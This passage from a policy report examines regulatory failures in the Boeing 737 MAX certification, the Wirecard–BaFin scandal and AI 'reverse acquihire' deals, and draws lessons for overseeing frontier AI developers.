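That decision was less reckless than the estimate makes it sound, because the figure covered the whole life of the fleet and the FAA expected a fix much sooner. But the FAA still risked a second crash in the meantime. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

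### What happened to engineers who raised concerns

Some Boeing employees had raised concerns about MCAS years earlier. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead the system. In June 2016, one of Boeing's certifying staff asked what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague didn't think so, but acknowledged that if a pilot fought the system, the plane might end up badly out of trim. Boeing made minor adjustments, but nobody reported these concerns to the FAA.

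Managers rejected other warnings. In 2013 they turned down an engineer's request for a backup measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote that production pressure was endangering safety. He later testified that he had suggested halting production temporarily, as the military would, and that the programme's general manager had replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production.

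A whistleblower gave the committee a November 2016 internal Boeing survey of authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers. Federal rules require aircraft designers to limit the damage that fragments of a broken engine can do, and the MAX's rudder cable was exposed to such fragments. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected to approving the design, but their managers approved it anyway. In February 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the refusal a week later.

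In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues kept quiet. However, 71 percent said their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests that respondents mainly distrusted people higher up. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

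### The reform law, the prosecution and the return of authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who certify large aircraft on its behalf, and companies may not stop them from talking to the agency. A supervisor who improperly pressures them can face a civil penalty.

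The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA over pilot training. It agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to a settlement worth about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors had charged.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the settlement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

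That May, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea in December 2024. The Justice Department made a new deal with Boeing not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates, the final sign-off on each new aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It began returning this work to Boeing in September 2025, when the FAA (2025) announced that the two would issue certificates in alternating weeks. Based on eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that inspections had found comparable quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It let Boeing issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes Boeing's progress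 in improving quality and regaining regulators' trust as crucial to raising production.

The alternating weeks made a reasonable test because the same factories worked under both arrangements. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, so the test cannot show how well the company will do once the agency turns its attention elsewhere.

Airways points out that these certificates cover individual aircraft and do not approve a design. MCAS got through at the design approval stage. Boeing still has delegated powers in design approval too, since the FAA renewed its overall authorisation for three years in May 2025. But the agency now appears to keep more of the important work for itself. When it approved a smaller version of the MAX in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety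 assessments and other critical areas.

### Capture, thin staffing or honest error?

The House committee called the FAA's poor oversight a result of "regulatory capture". If so, it was weakening capture.

There is good evidence that the FAA favoured Boeing in some decisions. Its managers overruled their own experts on the rudder cable and, after Boeing appealed, on the lightning protection. The agency also excused the MAX from a modern system for alerting crews to faults, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company failed to improve. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not collected the extra money.

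MCAS itself is a weaker example, because the FAA officials who agreed to drop it from the manual did not know how powerful it had become and so were not knowingly doing Boeing a favour. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA's own review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of FAA regulations.

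Whether this counts as capture depends on the definition. The MCAS case probably qualifies under Wei and colleagues' definition, but Carpenter and Moss also require intent. The 2013 minutes show that employees intended to avoid extra scrutiny and training costs, but they may have believed that the system was safe. The committee found it difficult to tell whether Boeing's lack of openness was deliberate deception or poor judgment.

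Thin staffing explains much of what the FAA missed better than regulatory capture does, but the industry still bears some responsibility. In 2015, companies were urging the FAA to expand delegation while union representatives warned that it could not supervise the designees it already had. An agency that short of staff will miss problems even if all its officials are independent, and it will find it hard to refuse a company whose help it needs to do its work.

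### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run most of the safety tests on their own products. As at Boeing, the people who understand the system best work for the company that wants to sell it. Competition limits a company's power, but it can also push these employees to hurry. Boeing was cutting costs and trying to save time because of Airbus's new aircraft.

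The history of MCAS suggests two problems to look for in AI testing. A developer may get a worrying result that no rule requires it to disclose, as Boeing did in 2012. It may also change a model after testing it, or give it new tools, so that the earlier results no longer describe the model customers use. Outside groups have reviewed some developers' risk reports, but these groups depend largely on the developers for access.

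The comparison between Boeing and AI developers fails on legal authority. Boeing's representatives used powers that belonged to the FAA, and the FAA could take those powers back, as it did in 2019 and 2022. AI developers in the United States are not testing on a regulator's behalf, because they need no equivalent of an aircraft's design approval before they release a model, although at least one state has passed a law requiring outside audits. They also have no agreed standards for most of the harms they test for, whereas aviation engineers work to detailed standards built up over decades of accident investigations, such as the principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophe.

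The FAA could also ground the aircraft, and it kept the MAX out of service for more than 18 months. Airlines lost money, but they had other aircraft to fly. A dominant AI provider's customers would have no alternative, so a regulator might not dare to switch off the provider's systems even if it had the legal power to do so. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, an order to withdraw it would not remove the copies people already had.

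A new AI regulator would probably start with less expertise of its own than the FAA had and face the same pressure to let companies do the checking, so some of the 2020 reforms would suit it. Requiring companies to report bad test results and later changes, and giving their testers the right to speak directly to the regulator, would help even an agency with 45 employees overseeing 1,500 at a company.

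## Wirecard and BaFin: a regulator that acted against a company's critics

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, trusted the payments company Wirecard, much as the FAA trusted Boeing's account of its own aircraft. But BaFin also acted against people who were warning investors about Wirecard. In 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint that named two journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist.

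### The business in Asia

Wirecard, based near Munich, handled card payments for shops and websites. Its reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

A company needs a licence to collect card payments on a merchant's behalf. Wirecard had one in Europe through its own bank. Elsewhere, it said it worked through licensed partners, the largest in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly processed payments for customers that Wirecard brought them. Wirecard recorded the customers' entire fees as its own revenue and the partners' share as a cost. It also promised to cover the partners' losses, and said that cash backing this promise was held in escrow accounts run by outside trustees. An auditor could therefore verify the cash only through the trustees or their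 banks.

Prosecutors allege that Wirecard's managers invented this business. Much of the early evidence came from the *Financial Times*, whose reporting the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, summarised in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). According to the review, internal documents showed that three partners had supplied 95 percent of Wirecard's operating profit in 2016. The newspaper also obtained a list of 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through the Dubai partner. Eight had stopped trading before the supposed payments, and 15 had never heard of the partner. Reporters who visited partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines found very small premises or none.

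The newspaper also suspected "round-tripping", in which a company sends money to an outsider who returns it disguised as payment for goods or services. In 2015 a fund in Mauritius bought an Indian payments business for $37 million. Six weeks later it sold the business and a loss-making chain of currency kiosks to Wirecard for $326 million. The fund's ultimate owners were unknown.

### What short sellers do

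A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. Someone who borrows a share, sells it for €100 and buys it back for €60 makes €40, minus the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to €150 instead, the short seller loses €50, and potential losses have no upper limit.

Short sellers act as a check because they make money by finding out what is wrong with a company. Most other people who follow it closely, including its executives, shareholders and bankers, gain when its share price rises. But a short seller can also profit by spreading a false rumour, which is market manipulation, and BaFin had a duty to investigate that.

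In February 2016 Zatarra Research, which had never published research before, accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering. The next month BaFin began investigating traders who had bet against Wirecard's shares. The journalist Landgraf reports that Fraser Perring, who co-wrote Zatarra's report, later said BaFin had clearly protected Wirecard and had gone after its critics like the company's personal attack dog. Perring had a financial interest in Wirecard's fall and a grievance against BaFin. His description is also incomplete, because BaFin forwarded a press article about Zatarra's allegations to the body examining Wirecard's accounts.

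### From the first reports to the insolvency

On January 30, 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Two days later BaFin opened an investigation into possible manipulation of Wirecard's share price. On February 15 it requested an examination of the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. On February 18 it banned investors from taking out new short positions in Wirecard, or increasing existing ones, for two months. BaFin had never before imposed such a ban for a single company. ESMA, which gives an opinion on such bans, supported this one.

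In late March Wirecard announced that a law firm it hired had finished investigating the Singapore allegations, and that the resulting corrections would change its 2017 revenue by only €1.5 million. The *Financial Times* then questioned whether the partner business was real. On April 10 BaFin filed its complaint with the Munich prosecutors against two of the newspaper's journalists and several traders for suspected market manipulation. Two weeks later Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with the full approval of its auditor, EY.

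Wirecard was also putting pressure on its critics. In March 2019 it sued the *Financial Times* in Munich, alleging misuse of business secrets. Private investigators watched short sellers in London, including one who had helped write the Zatarra report. Journalists and investors who had looked into Wirecard received emails from hackers trying to steal their passwords. Researchers traced the emails to an Indian company but could not establish who had paid for them.

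In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published its findings about the Dubai partner's clients, and within a week Wirecard appointed the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG's report came out on April 28, 2020. Wirecard could not produce trustees' bank statements for an escrow balance of €1 billion, but it told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. BaFin opened an investigation into Wirecard's own statements the next day, and on June 2 it filed a criminal complaint against the company.

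On June 16 EY told Wirecard that the banks supposed to be holding €1.9 billion had said the documents confirming the balances were forged. Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25. According to Landgraf, the company had operated undisturbed for almost a year and a half after BaFin acted against its critics, and had raised several billion euros from investors. The ban itself explains little of that delay, because it ended in April 2019 and the *Financial Times* kept publishing. EY's approval of the accounts probably reassured investors more than the ban did.

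### Why BaFin went after the critics

BaFin had more direct powers over the traders than over the company's accounts. It could investigate market manipulation itself, but a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined listed companies' accounts first. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank, but treated the parent company as a technology business. It could take over an examination of the accounts early only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, and ESMA found that FREP gave BaFin too little information to judge that work. The two bodies also misunderstood each other's role in cases of suspected fraud.

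In mid-February 2019 the Munich prosecutors also warned BaFin that another attack on Wirecard's shares was coming. The warning came from Wirecard's lawyers, who had told the prosecutors an elaborate story of attempted extortion involving a second news organisation. BaFin announced the short-selling ban within days, before anyone had established whether the story was true.

The same prosecutors had reportedly been harder to persuade when the suspicion concerned Wirecard. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/20* (2021) records a questioner at a parliamentary hearing citing a report in *Stern* magazine that a tax inspector had raised early concerns about Wirecard with the prosecutors, who saw too little initial suspicion to open a case.

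FREP also relied heavily on the company. While it was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, Wirecard hired an outside firm to look into Zatarra's allegations. FREP received that firm's interim report on December 1, 2016, found no errors, and closed its examination the same day. In February 2017 *Manager Magazin* raised new doubts about the accounts, and BaFin asked FREP whether it had dealt with them. FREP asked Wirecard for information and received a company press release, two short analysts' notes and a breakdown of some figures. Wirecard also reminded FREP that the article had appeared amid attacks by short sellers. Four days after its request, FREP concluded that there was no concrete sign of false accounting.

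Officials may also have found it hard to believe Wirecard was a fraud because it was a national champion, a company whose success a government treats as the country's own. Germany had few large technology companies, and Wirecard was a rare new one in the DAX. Chancellor Angela Merkel lobbied for it on a visit to China in 2019, months after the first *Financial Times* reports from Singapore. According to the *Daily Herald*, she told the parliamentary inquiry that Wirecard had received no special treatment. Even if so, the government was promoting the company abroad while BaFin had an examination of its accounts under way.

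### What the two inquiries found

ESMA reviewed how BaFin and FREP had supervised Wirecard's accounts from 2015 onwards. It concluded that both had enough skilled staff. Understaffing therefore explains less here than it did at the FAA. FREP's press monitoring covered German newspapers, and BaFin's daily digest included foreign ones only in exceptional cases. The *Financial Times* published 12 blog articles about Wirecard's accounts between April 2015 and November 2016, but FREP did not select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination. Other teams at BaFin knew of a complaint that pointed to accounting problems but did not pass it to the accounts team.

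ESMA did not review the short-selling ban. Having supported the ban in 2019, it would not have been an independent judge of it.

ESMA examined BaFin's independence. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, and some described actions BaFin had not yet taken. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but it did not have a full record of their telephone calls.

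Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team, which gathered the information used to spot risky companies, traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin replied that these employees were a very small proportion of the team and that a superior had reviewed every trade for use of inside information. ESMA was still concerned because BaFin did not know what shares its employees held. In January 2021 BaFin reported one employee to prosecutors for suspected insider trading, after finding that the employee had sold Wirecard-linked investments the day before the company disclosed problems with its cash balances.

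The German parliament's committee of inquiry began work in October 2020 and published its final report in June 2021, according to the Bundestag. The 4,500-page report was scathing about EY. Opposition members also presented 675 pages of their own findings, which concluded that the authorities had systematically failed despite many early signs of wrongdoing. They blamed a German "siege mentality", according to Bloomberg Law's *German 'Siege Mentality' Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021).

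### What happened afterwards

The Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the two journalists in September 2020. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, and the official in charge of securities supervision, Elisabeth Roegele, lost their posts in 2021. Mark Branson, who had run the Swiss financial regulator, replaced Hufeld that August. A new law ended FREP's role and, from 2022, gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts, with powers to search premises and seize documents. It also restricted trading by BaFin's staff.

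Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. Braun denies taking part in any fraud. He says the partner business was real and that others, led by the fugitive former board member Jan Marsalek, stole the proceeds without his knowledge. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge said extensive investigation had produced no sign that the business existed, and that the court dismissed Braun's account as speculation. Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant who ran Wirecard's Dubai operation, has largely confirmed the charges.

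On December 3, 2026, the 298th day of the trial, the judge discussed a schedule with a verdict on January 14, 2027, though further delays are possible, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. The indictment put the losses from the fraud at €3 billion. Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the total damage from the collapse at about €24 billion. Some 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*.

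### Did Wirecard capture BaFin?

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone alleging capture must first identify the public interest. Here it is fairly clear, since investors need accurate accounts and an honest market. BaFin could reply that it was protecting the honest market, because a trader who knows a damaging article is coming and sells first cheats everyone else.

The ban and the complaint favoured Wirecard, and BaFin took both steps before anyone had settled whether the critics were right. But BaFin also requested an examination of the accounts three days before the ban and reported Wirecard to prosecutors three weeks before the insolvency, neither of which a regulator determined to shield the company would have done.

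The evidence that Wirecard was responsible is strongest for the ban. The company had an obvious motive to discredit its critics, and BaFin heard its extortion story just before making the decision. If BaFin imposed the ban because of that story, Wirecard obtained the ban by deceiving a regulator, which Wei and colleagues count among the ways companies capture policy.

Incompetence is a better explanation than capture for the failure to examine the accounts between 2016 and 2018. Wirecard did not cause officials to ignore the foreign press or withhold complaints from colleagues. Trading by BaFin staff doesn't settle whether the regulator was captured either. An employee who owned Wirecard shares would lose money if the critics succeeded, but ESMA's review does not establish whether employees were betting on the share price to rise or fall, and nobody has linked their trades to BaFin's decisions.

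### Treating criticism as the threat

A regulator can protect a fraud unintentionally. BaFin justified the short-selling ban by citing Wirecard's importance to the economy and the threat to market confidence. By that reasoning, the more important a company is, the stronger the case for shielding its share price, whether or not the allegations against it are true. If they are true, investors learn of the problem from the falling price, and officials who stop the fall keep the public misinformed. Officials who equate a company's success with the national interest may come to see the company as the victim of its critics.

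National security can have the same effect. The Defense Department helped AT&T avoid a breakup in 1956 because it needed Bell Labs, and defenders of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper later argued that the merger served national security. A government that relied on a dominant AI provider for defence, or saw it as the country's best hope against a foreign rival, might regard an employee who disclosed a failed safety test as a danger to the country.

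A regulator could guard against this by examining an allegation before acting against the people who made it, and by requiring the teams responsible for each task to share what they know. Allegations about AI would be harder to check than those about Wirecard. Two banks could confirm whether €1.9 billion existed, but no equivalent check can settle whether an AI model is dangerous, so a company and its allies in government could keep calling critics alarmists for much longer.

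## Microsoft and Inflection: absorbing an AI rival without buying the company

A company can absorb a rival through a deal that it does not have to report to competition authorities, so they may not review it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a start-up that built AI models and a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have made similar licence-and-hire deals, which lawyers often call "reverse acquihires".

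### How merger control works

Competition authorities review one company's purchase of another under rules known as merger control. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a large purchase. According to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, a purchase is reportable only if the buyer ends up holding voting shares, assets or similar interests worth more than $133.9 million. If those holdings are worth $535.5 million or less, the companies must also meet minimum size requirements. These thresholds took effect on February 17, 2026, as Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments*.

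The companies must then wait, normally 30 days, before they close the deal. Illinois Lawyer Now's *New federal premerger filing thresholds set* (2026) explains that an agency with concerns can issue a "second request", a demand for extensive data, and can ask a court to stop the purchase. The agency can also negotiate a settlement, as the Justice Department did over the deal between Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper. The wait matters because a merger is hard to undo once staff have moved and products have been combined.

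Merger paperwork became lighter in 2026 after a federal judge in Texas struck down an expanded notification form that February, according to Crowell's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement*. However, Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Colorado and Washington now require parallel state filings for certain deals.

US authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to judge how far a merger would concentrate a market. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. If five companies have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the third and fourth companies merge, their combined share is 35 percent, which contributes 1,225 instead of 400 + 225. The index rises by 600, to 2,850. The increase is always twice the product of the two shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 15.

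Under the Merger Guidelines of December 2023, the authorities presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut this. The merger in the example easily meets both conditions. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the levels at 200 and 2,500. ION Analytics reported a prediction that the new level could lead the authorities to challenge mergers that reduce six equal companies to five, which they had rarely done outside the energy industry. Such a merger raises the index from 1,667 to 2,222.

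The Trump administration kept these guidelines. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected calls to replace them, and the Justice Department's antitrust division took the same position, according to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden era merger guidelines*. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still lists them as the agencies' guidelines.

The index is a poor guide to acquisitions of start-ups because it depends on current market shares. If a company with half the market buys a start-up with 1 percent, the index rises by exactly 100 points, just short of the increase that triggers the presumption. The authorities can still object that a dominant company is removing a future competitor, but they then have to argue about what the start-up would have become.

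### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to create "personal AI for everyone". Microsoft, one of its investors, later hired some of its employees in a deal that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives the fullest public account of the deal's terms, although the CMA removed the sums.

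Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft paid Inflection for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, and made a second payment in return for a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. It also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the engineers it had hired so the start-up could keep running during a transition.

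RTTNews' *UK's Antitrust Regulator Clears Microsoft, Inflection AI Partnership* (2024) puts the potential value of the deal at about $650 million. Press reports in March 2024 split this into about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue.

Inflection survived as a company and kept Pi, along with its intellectual property and the right to license its models to others. It appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips.

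### Why the UK authority called it a merger

Microsoft told the CMA that no merger had taken place. It said that the Inflection employees it hired had each chosen to resign and accept an offer, that others had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It also said that it needed the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit, and that it did not want to own a second chatbot.

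The test in UK merger law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, where an enterprise is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company that only hires people and buys equipment on the open market does not acquire an enterprise. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have assembled that way.

The CMA concluded that the deal counted as a merger. Microsoft got a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately and continue much of its work from Inflection. AI models go out of date quickly without further development, so the CMA regarded the people who develop them as the core of the business. It held that the team and its know-how would have been enough for a merger even without the licence.

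The CMA also needed to show that the merged business supplied at least a quarter of some service in the UK. It found a combined share of chatbot visits above 25 percent, of which Inflection contributed between 0 and 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI gave it material influence over the company. If it had not counted ChatGPT, the CMA might have had no power to review the deal.

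The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had few users and had not sustained its user growth. It was designed to be emotionally intelligent, but rivals told the CMA that this put little pressure on them and that they could easily copy its features. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's models named anything that made them more attractive than competing models.

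This was a reasonable judgment about a struggling start-up, and the CMA looked at Inflection's plans as well as its market share. But it came more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring. The formal inquiry opened on July 16 and ended on September 4, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). If the CMA had found a problem, it would have had to rebuild a company whose team had already been working for Microsoft for months.

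Steptoe's *Global Competition Review quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's decision to clear Microsoft/Inflection* (2024) reports a competition lawyer's warning that a vast number of companies might now have to ask whether their hiring counts as a merger. The concern has some basis, since the CMA said that a team alone can be an enterprise. But few companies hire nearly all of a competitor's staff at once, and the CMA has not claimed power over every AI partnership. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* reports that the CMA declined to review Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral, under which Microsoft would hold less than 1 percent of the shares and could not influence the company's policy.

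The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger but did not review it. Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an EU review automatically, so seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about another company that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. The seven then withdrew their requests.

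### Why US law can miss these deals

American Action Forum's *FTC eyes reverse acquihires in AI sector* explains that the duty to notify applies only when a company buys voting securities or assets. Employees are not assets a company can sell. US authorities generally treat a patent licence as an asset only if it is exclusive, because the owner then gives up the right to use the technology. Buying non-voting shares does not trigger notification either. A buyer can therefore combine a non-exclusive licence, a round of hiring and a non-voting stake without having to notify the authorities.

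However, US rules forbid companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC had begun examining whether licence-and-hire deals in AI broke this rule, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Mintz's *AI acquihires under fire* (2026) adds that Ferguson left open when such a deal amounts to an acquisition of assets. By March the head of the FTC's antitrust staff was saying that the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

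That will be hard to prove, because a buyer may have other reasons for choosing this structure. It can get the engineers within days and leave behind the products, customers and debts it does not want. The fines are also small for these companies. At a little over $50,000 a day, a year-long violation would cost less than $20 million.

The authorities can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, as FTC commissioner Mark Meador stressed in Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), but they first have to learn of it. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing tools were enough.

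### From Adept to Poolside

Since the Inflection deal, large technology companies have made similar arrangements with start-ups at several levels of the AI industry. Adept, Character.AI and Poolside built AI models, and Windsurf made a programming tool. Scale AI prepared training data, and Enfabrica and Groq designed chips. Most of the sums below come from press reports.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Sum | What the buyer got | Known regulatory response |
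|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | about $650 million | licence, almost all staff | UK treated it as a merger and cleared it; FTC inquiry |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | about $330 million | licence, chief executive, most of the staff | FTC asked for details |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | about $2.7 billion | licence, both founders, about 30 others | Justice Department inquiry |
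| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | over $14 billion | 49 percent stake, chief executive | none known |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | about $2.4 billion | licence, chief executive, some engineers | none known |
| September 2025 | Nvidia, Enfabrica | about $900 million | licence, chief executive, other staff | none known |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $17–20 billion | licence, founder, an estimated 150–200 engineers | Justice Department inquiry |
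| August 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | licence, job offers to 109 staff, a stake | none known |

No US authority is known to have blocked or reversed any of these deals. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that break antitrust law.

Meta's purchase differs from the others because it gave Meta a large stake in Scale AI, a supplier to competitors including Google and OpenAI. Both reportedly moved work elsewhere after the deal. Google's deal with Windsurf came just after OpenAI's plan to buy the whole start-up for about $3 billion fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of Windsurf within days.

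Nvidia's deal with Groq is the largest case and the closest to a dominant company's main business. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train and run AI models, and Groq had designed a competing chip for running them. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's designs and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other key staff. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the deal appeared "structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

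Published figures for the price differ because some leave out payments to employees. Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Shareholders suing over the deal say about $3 billion more went to some executives and employees as restricted Nvidia stock, which would bring the total to $20 billion (Kwon, *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전*, 2026).

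Nvidia's accounts also support the view that it was paying mostly for something other than a licence to use some designs. It valued the technology it obtained at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Goodwill includes the value of a trained team, and under US accounting rules a company records new goodwill only when it acquires a business. So for accounting purposes Nvidia treated the deal as the acquisition of a business. This does not settle whether the deal was legally an acquisition, because merger law defines the term differently.

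The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed". It can point out that Groq still exists and may license its technology to others. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes fines as possible but an order to reverse the deal as unlikely.

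Groq has since raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Groq used to compete with Nvidia but is now its customer, and it plans to install Nvidia equipment built on Groq's own former technology, according to Downing (2026) in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*.

A court may examine Groq's deal with Nvidia before any regulator does. In October 2026 two former engineers who had held shares sued Groq's directors in Delaware, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They allege that the directors handed over Groq's technology and workforce without a shareholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price. Groq denies the claims and says the deal brought considerable value to investors and employees. The suit could make such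 deals riskier for directors, but it concerns how much shareholders received, not whether Nvidia's customers lost an alternative.

### Open takeovers: OpenAI and xAI

A conventional takeover gives more people a chance to object. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the company, so Musk could not bypass the board by appealing to shareholders. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days. If it had accepted, competition authorities could have examined a merger between two leading developers, and state attorneys general could have asked whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price.

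The bid may have influenced OpenAI even though it failed. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would exchange some of its rights for a stake in the business, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to give the nonprofit much less. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept formal control and received a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's value had risen a lot by then, so the bid's effect on the size of the stake is uncertain. OpenAI has called the bid a sham intended to disrupt the company.

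In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in a share exchange that valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk already controlled both, and SpaceX had no AI models that competed with xAI's, so the number of independent AI developers stayed the same and the concentration index for AI models would not have changed. But the purchase tied an AI developer, which already owned the social network X, to a company that the US government relies on for launches and satellite communications. The government's reliance on AT&T helped to protect that company in 1956.

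### Do companies buy rivals to shut them down?

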